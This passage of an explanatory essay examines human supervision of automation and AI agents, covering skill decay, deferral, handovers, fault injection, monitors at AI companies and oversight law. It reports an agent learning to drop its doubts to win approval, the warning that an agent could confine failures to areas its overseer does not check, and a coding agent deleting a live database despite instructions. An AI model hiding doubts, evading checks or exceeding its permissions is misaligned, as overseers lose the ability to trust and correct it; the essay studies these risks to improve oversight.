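Even if the software was responsible, three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark one, and searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, while lost knowledge would need retraining. A study could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not and testing all of them without it at intervals.

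Operators need practice to keep their skills, but reliable automation gives them little. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on training. She also found it ironic that companies train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence in situations the procedures don't cover. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the criticism to the field of human factors itself, which relies mainly on training, procedures, design and automation. They use "irony" in Bainbridge's sense, to mean a solution that makes the problem worse.

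### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They also argue that extended use of AI gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires, such as critical judgement and knowledge of the task, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

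Developers commonly use people's approval to train language models and to judge whether agents are doing well. Suppose an agent can present a plan frankly, listing its doubts, or in a polished form that leaves them out. An alert reviewer approves 80 per cent of the frank plans but only 60 per cent of the polished ones, because the reviewer notices the missing doubts and asks about them. A tired reviewer approves 70 per cent of the frank plans, since the doubts look like extra work, and 95 per cent of the polished ones. Training on the tired reviewer's approvals would therefore teach the agent to leave out its doubts, while training on the alert reviewer's would teach it to list them. Polished plans are also easier to approve without reading, so the tired reviewer reads even less carefully and the next round of training uses poorer approvals.

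This loop can produce its result without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop and do not show that it has happened in a deployed system, but they cite related findings, such as that users prefer models that flatter them. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not check could confine its failures to those areas.

The claim that oversight itself damages skill goes further than the evidence. Most of the studies Mitchell and colleagues cite concern people who hand work over to AI, which a person can do without supervising anything. Reviewing may even build skill if the reviewer learns which judgements were wrong. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three, and their success with silent defects rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They did not check more often,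 but their checks were better targeted. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain, but the gain is still hard to reconcile with the view that overseeing an agent must make people worse at it. The danger seems greater when supervisors never learn what they missed, as is usual with silent failures.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People in the coding experiment did improve within an hour or two, which gives the objection some support. But they improved after seeing their mistakes, and their confidence matched their results no better in the second round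 than in the first, which supports the reply.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records of the agent's actions would solve the problem, and they propose several such tools. But people need the same fading abilities to use an explanation, and in the experiments on transparency, explanations sometimes led people to accept a wrong answer. Tools also do little for a reviewer at the end of a long day of approvals. For that, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers provide breaks, rotation and regular work without AI.

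The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to align AI systems, meaning to make them reliably act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the necessary advances, that existing safety frameworks and laws depend on oversight now, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers could itself produce badly aligned systems. A more modest form of the objection is harder to dismiss. If agents fail rarely enough, total harm can fall even while their supervisors get worse at catching failures. In the plant example, harm halved even though supervisors were five times as likely to fail, but only because automation removed nine-tenths of the hazardous events without adding new ones. Harm would fall less if users responded to better agents by giving them larger and riskier tasks.

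## Designing systems that people can supervise

Most remedies for one of the three hazards make another worse. A machine that passes every doubtful case to a person will fail abruptly less often, but it gives that person more work. A display that explains each decision makes the system more transparent, but it takes time to read. Designers therefore have to decide which hazard a particular supervisor can handle best.

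### Keeping a machine within its limits

The simplest defence against brittleness is to state where a machine works and prevent its use elsewhere, as Ford does by limiting BlueCruise to certain roads. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for the research organisation MITRE, asks for finer distinctions, with the system informing its operator when to rely on it, when to watch it more closely and when its performance is unacceptable.

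A stated limit helps only if somebody notices when the system has passed it. If the garden controller's manual warns about frost, the warning will not help an owner who is asleep on the first cold night. A thermometer that locks the valve below freezing will work while the owner sleeps, but designers can build such a lock only for conditions they foresaw.

For other conditions, they can add a detector that compares each new input with the data used to train the system. Such detectors can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained image models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models scored the house numbers as more typical of the training data than new photographs of animals and vehicles.

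Even a good detector of edge cases creates work for the person supervising the system. In the earlier example, a brittle system made about 100 errors in 10,000 cases, 90 of them in the 200 edge cases. A detector that flags 90 per cent of edge cases and 5 per cent of ordinary ones would send the person 670 cases, which contain about 81 of the errors. If conditions change and the share of edge cases rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the person receives 2,200 cases, and the detector misses about 98 errors instead of 19.

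Deferral means passing a decision to a person. It is worthwhile when

p > q + h / C

where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *q* the chance that the person would be wrong, *h* the cost of the person's time and *C* the cost of an error. If an error costs £200, the person's time costs £4 and the person errs in 3 per cent of cases, the machine should defer whenever its own chance of error exceeds 5 per cent. But deferred cases tend to be harder than average. If people get 15 per cent of them wrong, the threshold rises to 17 per cent. A designer who relies on people's average accuracy will therefore send them many cases that were better left to the machine.

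### Handing over in time

Deferral also fails if the person has too little time to respond. In HAT Lab's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), NASA researchers argue that automation should involve a person when it nears its limits. How early it should do so depends on how long people need to respond, which researchers have studied most in cars.

Christian Gold and colleagues asked drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car either five or seven seconds before it reached a hazard (*"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, 2013). Drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after resuming control (*Transition to Manual*, 2014).

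A car that can detect trouble only seven seconds ahead needs a way to stop safely by itself. McDermott and colleagues similarly require a system to maintain its own safety if the operator is absent. An earlier warning would give the driver more time, but predictions further ahead are less certain, so the car would also hand over control unnecessarily more often.

People can catch up more easily when a task is slower. In one of the NASA experiments that Battiste and colleagues summarise, 35 airline pilots helped an aircraft in trouble from the ground. Some had already been monitoring it along with other flights, while the rest were handed the flight with only a one-sentence message. The researchers found no difference in performance and concluded that good displays let people catch up quickly. Planning a diversion allows far more time than avoiding an obstacle on the road, so the result does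 not carry over to drivers.

### Observability, predictability and directability

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed three requirements for machines that work closely with people: observability, predictability and directability. The first two are much like the visible state and predictable behaviour described earlier. Directability means that people can influence what the machine does. Johnson and Vera apply all three in both directions, so the machine should also be able to detect what people are doing and take their plans into account.

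One example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The original model moved at random until it bumped into something. A later model builds a map of the room, which makes cleaning faster and lets the owner see which areas are clean, find out how long the job will take and schedule the next one. The manufacturer had to change how the robot navigated to make this possible, because a system is sometimes opaque as a result of the method it uses, and a better display cannot make it transparent.

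MITRE's guide turns such principles into dozens of statements of what a system "shall" do, several of which address failures described earlier. A system shall tell the user what information it did not consider, which Mercado's students needed to know to catch their agent's mistakes. It shall also direct the operator's attention early enough for them to intervene, and report when its abilities do not match the task.

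McDermott and colleagues cite research for most of these statements, but those citations do not show that a system meeting all of them would be easier to supervise. Some of the statements also conflict. One requires behaviour that operators find predictable "under all circumstances", while another requires the system to adjust its actions as the demands on the operator change. A buyer could test a narrower requirement, for example that nine out of ten trained operators correctly predict the system's next action in twenty specified situations.

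A supervisor who sees a problem can do little about it without a way to redirect the machine. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. Those instructions were text, which the agent could fail to follow. A database account without permission to delete would have prevented the loss. Yan and colleagues describe permissions and separate environments for agents as the first line of defence.

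Controls have a price too, since each new setting is another mode to learn and remember.

### Reducing the work of watching

Adaptive automation takes on more of a task when it detects that the person is overloaded. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe software that responds when a measure of the person's state, such as a physiological sign of workload, passes a preset threshold. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* reports a test of a related idea, in which 28 military personnel completed ten missions. In some missions, software suggested when to switch tasks and let people divide the work flexibly. Participants performed better relative to their workload with this help, but the benefit varied between roles and teams.

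Adaptive automation changes mode without a command, a problem familiar from the cockpit, and it does so when the person is busiest and probably least likely to notice. Battiste and colleagues accept a warning from earlier researchers that such systems take the authority to delegate away from the person. Adaptable automation changes only when the person asks, but asking adds a task when they are already busy. A compromise is to set the rule in advance. During a quiet spell, for instance, an operator could arrange for software to take over routine messages whenever more than three aircraft need attention.

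Designers can save reviewers more effort on approval requests, since many concern actions that could do little harm. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying what an agent may do without asking and grouping related actions so that a reviewer sees the whole change at once. Whether other actions need approval should depend on how much damage they could do and whether somebody could undo them. An agent does not need approval for every edit to a document with a saved history, because the reviewer can restore an earlier version, but it probably needs approval to email a customer.

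Reviewing in batches also delays the discovery of mistakes. If an agent misreads a test result in its second step, it may build the next thirty steps on that error, and the reviewer must then reject all of them. Batches should therefore be small enough that rejecting one wastes little work.

For the most serious decisions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest making approval harder. The reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence it. The agent might also offer alternatives instead of a single plan to accept or reject. These measures take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Many users will probably switch such measures off if they can.

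Automatic checks can cover anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a column of figures adds up. But silent defects pass such checks, as they did in the coding experiment described earlier. A display listing what the checks did not cover would at least show supervisors where to look.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to preserve skill, but this reduces output. If an agent doubles a developer's output, working without it one day in ten reduces total output by 5 per cent. The employer sees that loss immediately but sees the benefit only when the agent fails.

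### When to take control back

A designer who has arranged for either an agent or a person to run a project still needs a rule for switching between them. Yan and colleagues treat this as a problem of optimisation. They start from the idea that errors come in clusters, because an agent that has made a mistake goes on to work from false information. Their model uses a Hawkes process, in which each error raises the expected rate of further errors and the effect fades over time. A simplified version might be

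λ = 0.1 + 0.4 × (2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ + …)

where λ is the expected number of errors per hour, and *a*, *b* and so on are the hours since each past error. An agent with no recent errors makes one about every ten hours. Immediately after an error the rate is 0.5 per hour, and two hours later it is 0.2. If human control is worth its cost only while the rate exceeds 0.25, a person should take over for about 85 minutes after one error, and for about 145 minutes after two in quick succession.

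The full model also determines how carefully the person checks the work, and it applies a penalty to every handover. It sets the probability of a handover at each moment instead of an exact time, so it does not cover emergencies.

Yan and colleagues tested the clustering on records of real agents, using 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents pursued goals under constraints. On both sets, models that included past errors predicted later ones better than models that used only the context. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional. Errors can also cluster because one stretch of work is hard. In that case, a person who hands control back to the agent after a calm spell may be returning it to the same hard work.

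They tested the switching rules only in simulation. Their best learned policy scored higher than leaving the agent in charge throughout, and somewhat higher than leaving the person in charge. But when the simulation began under human control, the other seven learning methods they tried did no better than keeping the person in charge. The results were also sensitive to the fixed cost of human operation, which few companies know to within 25 per cent. When the agent started in control, raising that cost from 25 per cent below the baseline to 25 per cent above it cut the share of time under human control from 76 to 14 per cent.

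The model assumes that checking reduces later errors, that the supervisor learns of errors promptly, and that the person is reliable. Silent failures violate the second assumption. If errors went unnoticed for an hour, the policy would treat that hour as error-free, check less and hand control back sooner. The out-of-the-loop problem casts doubt on the third assumption, and the model's handover penalty does not depend on how long the person has been away. The study gives good reason to treat a recent error as a warning, but its simulated policies are not ready to be used for setting people's working hours.

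### NASA's ground station

NASA researchers combined several of these remedies in a ground station from which one person follows up to 30 airliners and helps their pilots when something goes wrong. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes the station, which displays alerts in three colours by urgency and shows whether the operator or someone else should act.

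The station had 13 "plays", which were prepared plans that divided a job between the person and the software. If a passenger fell seriously ill, for example, the operator selected the "medical emergency" play. A checklist then appeared with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue, and a planning program ranked the airports the aircraft could divert to.

Each play has preset weights for factors such as distance, weather and medical care. In one example, the program ranked Cheyenne above Denver, which was closer to the aircraft, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from its airport. An operator who thought arrival time mattered more could change the weights and see a new ranking.

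The weights were added in response to a complaint about an earlier version. One participant in the study of that version had not known whether the program was giving priority to weather, distance or time, and so had relied more on personal judgement. According to Shively, pilots had also found the program's numerical scores misleading. The new display replaced the scores with distances in nautical miles and descriptions in plain English.

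Shively's design also includes working agreements, which set in advance how much the software may do without approval. As the software improves, a team can give it more authority without reorganising the task. In the simulation, however, the operator was responsible for executing every recommendation, so the results do not show how well people supervise software that acts by itself.

After about three and a half hours of training, four dispatchers and two pilots tried the station with and without the new features. Each session lasted 50 minutes and required around six diversions. Their ratings averaged 8.5 on a scale where 9 meant a complete preference for the new version. One participant recalled making decisions when busy without looking at the paper checklist, which did not happen with the electronic one.

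The evidence that the features improved supervision is much weaker. Average reported workload was 1.7 with the features and 2.3 without them, but the difference could be due to chance in such a small group (p = .07). Battiste and colleagues report that measurements of where people looked also pointed to lower workload. Participants were significantly more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, but people can become more confident without choosing better. None of these ratings measured whether people caught a bad recommendation.

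Participants without the new features still had the planning program and some explanation of its advice, so the study compared two fairly helpful systems. When the researchers later installed similar tools on a flight deck, 12 pilots again preferred them, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ. Preference matters because people may not use a tool they dislike, but it is a poor substitute for measuring what they notice.

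### The machine as a teammate

The NASA researchers wanted automation to behave like a member of a crew. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out what this would require in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004). People who work together tacitly agree to keep one another informed and to warn one another if they can no longer do their part. They can predict and redirect one another's actions, and they maintain shared knowledge. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 did none of these things, and it did not warn the crew that it could no longer do its part.

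Johnson and Vera compare teamwork to playing a duet. The notes are the same as in a solo, but each player also has to coordinate with the other. They argue that machines need more of this ability to coordinate as they become more intelligent, and that designers who try to replace people usually end up relying on them anyway.

One of their examples is less convincing now than it was in 2019. They contrasted Tesla's driver assistance, which kept the driver involved, with Google's self-driving car, which treated people as passengers, and pointed out that only Tesla's system was on the market. US regulators have since found Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged too weak. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries passengers without a driver, though its cars still get help from remote staff. Sharing a task between a person and a machine does not in itself make it safer if the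 person has too little to do.

Reviews offer the proposal limited support. Lyons and colleagues find research on teams of people and machines less mature than research on human teams, and base much of their argument on the research on human teams. They mention an experiment in which participants were twice as likely to comply with a drone's route planner when they could see its reasons, but compliance helps only when the planner is right. A broader analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

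Critics object to describing machines as teammates. In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack qualities that trust between teammates depends on, and that designers should make machines complement people instead of imitating them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should build powerful tools under human control, and that calling machines teammates obscures who is responsible.

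Lyons and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the risk to trust when they contrast an autopilot, which a pilot treats as part of the controls, with an autonomous drone wingman, which the pilot must believe will "have his back". Software makes no such commitment, and a pilot who feels that it does may stop checking it. It can also become unclear who is responsible if reviewers come to see an agent's mistakes as a colleague's, since only people can answer for them.

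Most of the useful parts of the proposal do not depend on calling the software a teammate. A tool can also report what it left out, avoid interrupting a busy operator and accept a change of plan. NASA's experiments do not show whether the metaphor helps, because the researchers changed the software's features and not its name. To test the metaphor directly, researchers could give two groups identical software and describe it as a teammate to only one. Without evidence that the label improves supervision, designers have good reason to build these features without using it.

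### Designing a system for checking invoices

A town council might use AI agents to read 2,000 supplier invoices a day, match them to orders and prepare payments. In this invented example, the agents make 20 errors a day. Four reviewers have 1,200 minutes a day between them and need three minutes for most invoices, so they can check at most a fifth of the total. The designer adds one measure at a time:

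| Measure | Invoices sent to a person | Minutes | Errors still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send handwritten, foreign and very large invoices to people | 200 | 600 | 8 |
| Flag unfamiliar layouts | 90 | 270 | 5 |
| Check sums, duplicates and order numbers automatically | 42 | 126 | 3 |
| Require approval for any change of bank details | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Have reviewers process some invoices without the agents | 20 | 60 | 2 |
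| Total | 362 | 1,156 | 2 |

The last column is calculated as if reviewers notice every error in the invoices they open. If they miss one in five, about six errors get through instead of two. To help them, the screen shows the original invoice and order side by side, with a note of anything the agent could not find. This is independent evidence, and it is quicker to use than an account of the agent's reasoning.

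Ordinary payments can wait for approval in a batch, because the council can cancel them until the bank processes them that evening. A request to change a supplier's bank details may be fraudulent, and the council is unlikely to recover money sent to a fraudster. A reviewer therefore phones the supplier on a number already on file before seeing the agent's recommendation, so the review takes ten minutes instead of three.

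The plan leaves 44 minutes to spare, so a busy day creates a queue. If a popular accounting program changes its invoice layout, the detector might flag 600 invoices in one morning, which would take 30 hours to read. Suppliers normally allow several weeks for payment, so the council can hold the invoices and read ten to find out what changed. A hospital that used similar agents for urgent prescriptions could not wait, so it would need spare staff.

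After two confirmed errors of the same kind within an hour, the agents stop preparing that kind of payment. They resume only when somebody has found the cause, since errors may go unnoticed during a period when none are reported. Random checks and planted faults would give some idea of how many errors people miss.

If the council later wants to save time, it might compare how many minutes each measure takes to catch one error. The check on bank details takes 100 minutes per error caught, compared with 50 for the restriction on handwritten, foreign and very large invoices, but a single fraudulent change of account could cost more than all the other errors that day. The practice invoices catch no errors, so they are the easiest measure to cut, but cutting them would damage the reviewers' skills, and the damage might not show for months.

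## Testing whether supervision works, and what rules require

The invoice plan assumed that reviewers notice every error in the invoices they open. The council could test this by deliberately altering some invoices and counting how many alterations its reviewers catch, a method engineers call fault injection. It is the most direct test of a supervised system because the tester knows where every planted fault is, whereas in ordinary work nobody knows how many errors reviewers missed.

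### Measuring machine and supervisor together

Suppose a tester plants 100 faults in an AI agent's work. A monitoring program flags 90 of them, 60 of those flags reach a reviewer before the work goes out, the reviewer recognises 48, and somebody corrects 40 in time. The monitor's detection rate is 90 per cent and the reviewer's is 80 per cent, but the system stops only 40 per cent of the faults. The largest loss is the 30 flagged faults still in the queue for review when the work goes out, which neither rate measures.

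Organisations sometimes test a machine without testing the people who work with it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined airport body scanners that mark suspicious spots on an outline of a passenger, which an officer then checks. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had assessed the scanners' performance without considering how well officers did these checks. GAO recommended measuring the scanners and officers together for the next generation of scanners.

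The planted fault also has to enter the system where a real one would. Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing tested how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that these tests had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause this movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other alerts that such a fault would set off. Those alerts confused the Lion Air crew before MCAS activated.

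The National Academies call for tests at and beyond the limits of a system's competence, and for user tests before any software update that changes how people interact with the system. They also warn against relying on laboratory tests. An AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease matched human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. Dhanorkar and colleagues find that most experiments on the oversight of AI have the same weakness, because they use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success.

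A test of supervision should continue until somebody has fixed the fault. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose timing three delays: from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, almost nine-tenths of the total delay.

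Reaction time alone is a poor measure of a takeover. Drivers who had less warning in Gold's simulator reacted sooner but drove worse, so a tester should also record whether the person did the right thing and how long it took to regain steady control.

### Scores for awareness and workload

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what a supervisor knows at a given moment. This helps explain why people miss faults, which a count of missed faults can't do. The tester freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as how full a tank is, why it is filling and whether it will overflow in the next five minutes. The tester checks the answers against the simulation's record, so the score doesn't depend on how well people think they understand the situation.

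SAGAT needs a simulation that can be paused, which rules out most live work. It also relies partly on memory, so an operator who knows which dial to check may still fail a question about it when the displays are blank. Correct answers don't guarantee correct action either, since an operator who predicts an overflow may still close the wrong valve.

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), published by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how poorly they think they performed, each from 0 to 100. Suppose that the ratings, in that order, are 80, 10, 60, 70, 50 and 30. Their plain average is 50. In the original method, the person also chooses the more important scale from each of the 15 possible pairs, and each scale's weight is the number of times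 it was chosen. If the weights are 5, 0, 3, 4, 1 and 2, the score is

(5×80 + 0×10 + 3×60 + 4×70 + 1×50 + 2×30) / 15 ≈ 65

Researchers use both versions, so scores from different studies may not be comparable. The index also gives one figure for a whole task, which can hide a short peak in workload. A low score is a good result only if supervisors are still catching faults, because it may mean either that the design removed work or that they stopped checking.

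Easier measures of supervision can mislead. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers were highly confident about most of the defects they missed. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish the tasks in which they fixed a silent defect from those in which they missed it. Participants did spend longer on tasks in which they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 on the others), but some of the difference must be time spent on the repair.

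As described earlier, a reviewer who approves everything scores well on approval counts and average accuracy when faults are rare. Speed and satisfaction are no more reliable as measures of supervision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

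### Projected weapons at airports

For decades, airports have planted fictional threats in the live work of baggage screeners. In this technique, called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it presses a button, learns immediately that the threat was fictional, and examines the bag again without it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that regulators in many countries require the technique. It gives screeners practice at finding objects they would otherwise almost never see, and gives managers a score for each screener.

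That score can be a very unreliable way to compare screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared 333 cabin-baggage screeners' results on even and odd days. After seven months, the correlation was only 0.33, so a screener who did better than colleagues on even days often did not on odd days. Nearly all the screeners caught nearly every image, so their scores differed little. With a harder set of images, the correlation among 74 hold-baggage screeners was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16 months.

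Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), worked out how many images a fair score needs, using 1.2 million projections to 728 screeners at a European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

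kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Making a test with a reliability of 0.7 four times as long raises its reliability to about 0.9. At this airport, screeners needed to see 125 images on average for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They needed 481 for 0.9, the level that Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score has consequences for an individual. The average screener saw 345 images in half a year.

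The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored better on projected images were more likely to catch these items, so the scores reflect skill. But screeners caught 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images, some of which look artificial. A score from planted faults is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real faults get through.

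A catch rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, since a screener who flags every bag will never miss a weapon. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin screeners raised no alarms on bags without a projected threat, while one flagged 19 per cent of them. In hold baggage screening, where screeners do not see the passengers, the software can project images of entire harmless bags and count false alarms properly.

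### What ten faults can show

Most trials plant far fewer faults than an airport does. If a tester plants ten and reviewers catch eight, the obvious estimate is that they catch 80 per cent, but the true rate could easily be much higher or lower:

| Faults planted | Faults caught | 95 per cent confidence interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 30 | 24 | 61% to 92% |
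| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Reviewers with a true detection rate of only 44 per cent would still catch at least eight out of ten faults in about one trial in 40. Even a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 69 per cent. These ranges assume that the faults are typical of real ones and independent of each other, since ten versions of the same mistake reveal little more than one does.

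The council's reviewers open 362 invoices a day, about 90 each. If the council planted faults at the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, each reviewer would see 100 of them, a useful number, in about 38 working days. Reviewing the planted invoices would take the team about 31 of the 44 minutes a day that the plan left spare.

### Planting faults in the work of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same technique for people who oversee AI agents. They call the planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, different work or retraining. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. Their employer, Apollo Research, has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work, but they know of no published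 test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Because Apollo runs tests with planted failures, it might benefit from a rule requiring them.

Anthropic would also have difficulty testing its reviewers on enough planted faults. Its staff read about 50 records of agents' work a week, chosen from roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. At the airport's rate, those reviewers would see three planted faults every two weeks and need well over a year to reach 100. To get there sooner, the company would have to plant faults in a much larger share of the records, which would make faults more common than usual and might keep reviewers unusually alert.

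Mitchell and colleagues concede that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance. Keeping only the team's total is a partial safeguard, and the employer loses almost nothing by it when ten planted faults per person are too few to rank anyone. Airports do judge individual screeners, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold, but airports have hundreds of results for many screeners.

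Another objection is that reviewers learn what to expect from the tests. If they expect an altered bank account every Tuesday, they will look for one, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that people behave differently when they suspect a test. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but scores rose anyway, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity. Testers can reduce the problem by copying recent real errors and varying them often. They also need a reliable way to withdraw any fake invoices that reviewers miss before the council pays them.

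### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely.

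These duties cover brittleness and opacity more fully than workload. Article 14 does not limit how many cases one person may review. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not specify how much time they need. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, because training about it made no difference to the airline crews Mosier and Skitka tested.

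A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Separate checks keep the first reviewer's opinion from influencing the second, but both may make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

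None of this applied at the end of 2026. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws already cover.

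### Reactors, aircraft and weapons

Older safety rules put more weight on trials with trained people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff review control rooms against a guide called NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012. Under the guide, a plant's designer should finish with an "integrated system validation", in which operating crews handle realistic events, including equipment failures, in a simulator. The guide is not itself law, and in May 2025 the president ordered the Commission to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, so the requirements behind the guide may change.

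For large airliners, US regulation 25.1302 requires manufacturers to show that a trained crew can use the cockpit equipment safely, item by item and in combination. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to extend such requirements to machine learning. In non-binding guidance from 2024, EASA asks developers of AI that assists people or works in a team with them to support users' situation awareness and provide explanations when users need them. In November 2025, EASA published a first formal proposal on how developers could show that their AI is trustworthy.

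The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though US military policy is often misread that way. It also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that senior review when there is an urgent military need.

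### Can a rule produce a capable supervisor?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require, so the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Officials can also blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

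The coding experiment supports a weaker version of this claim, since programmers missed most, but not all, of the silent defects. How well people catch errors also depends heavily on the task. An official who reviews a prediction that a defendant will reoffend has nothing to check it against at the time, while an invoice reviewer can compare the invoice with the order.

One reply is that a rule can require evidence that oversight works, not just a person's presence. Green himself proposes something similar, in which an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show research supporting its plan for human oversight. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

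Such a rule would need to specify the evidence in detail. A company that chose its own faults could plant easy ones and report a catch rate of 98 per cent, or plant only ten, too few for a reliable catch rate. A regulator could require at least 100 faults that an outside tester had modelled on real incidents, and require the company to report the share of sound work that reviewers wrongly rejected. The regulator would also have to decide what happens after a poor result. US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that they face sanctions if they do not. An AI company whose reviewers missed half the planted faults might have to slow its agents down until the reviewers could keep up.
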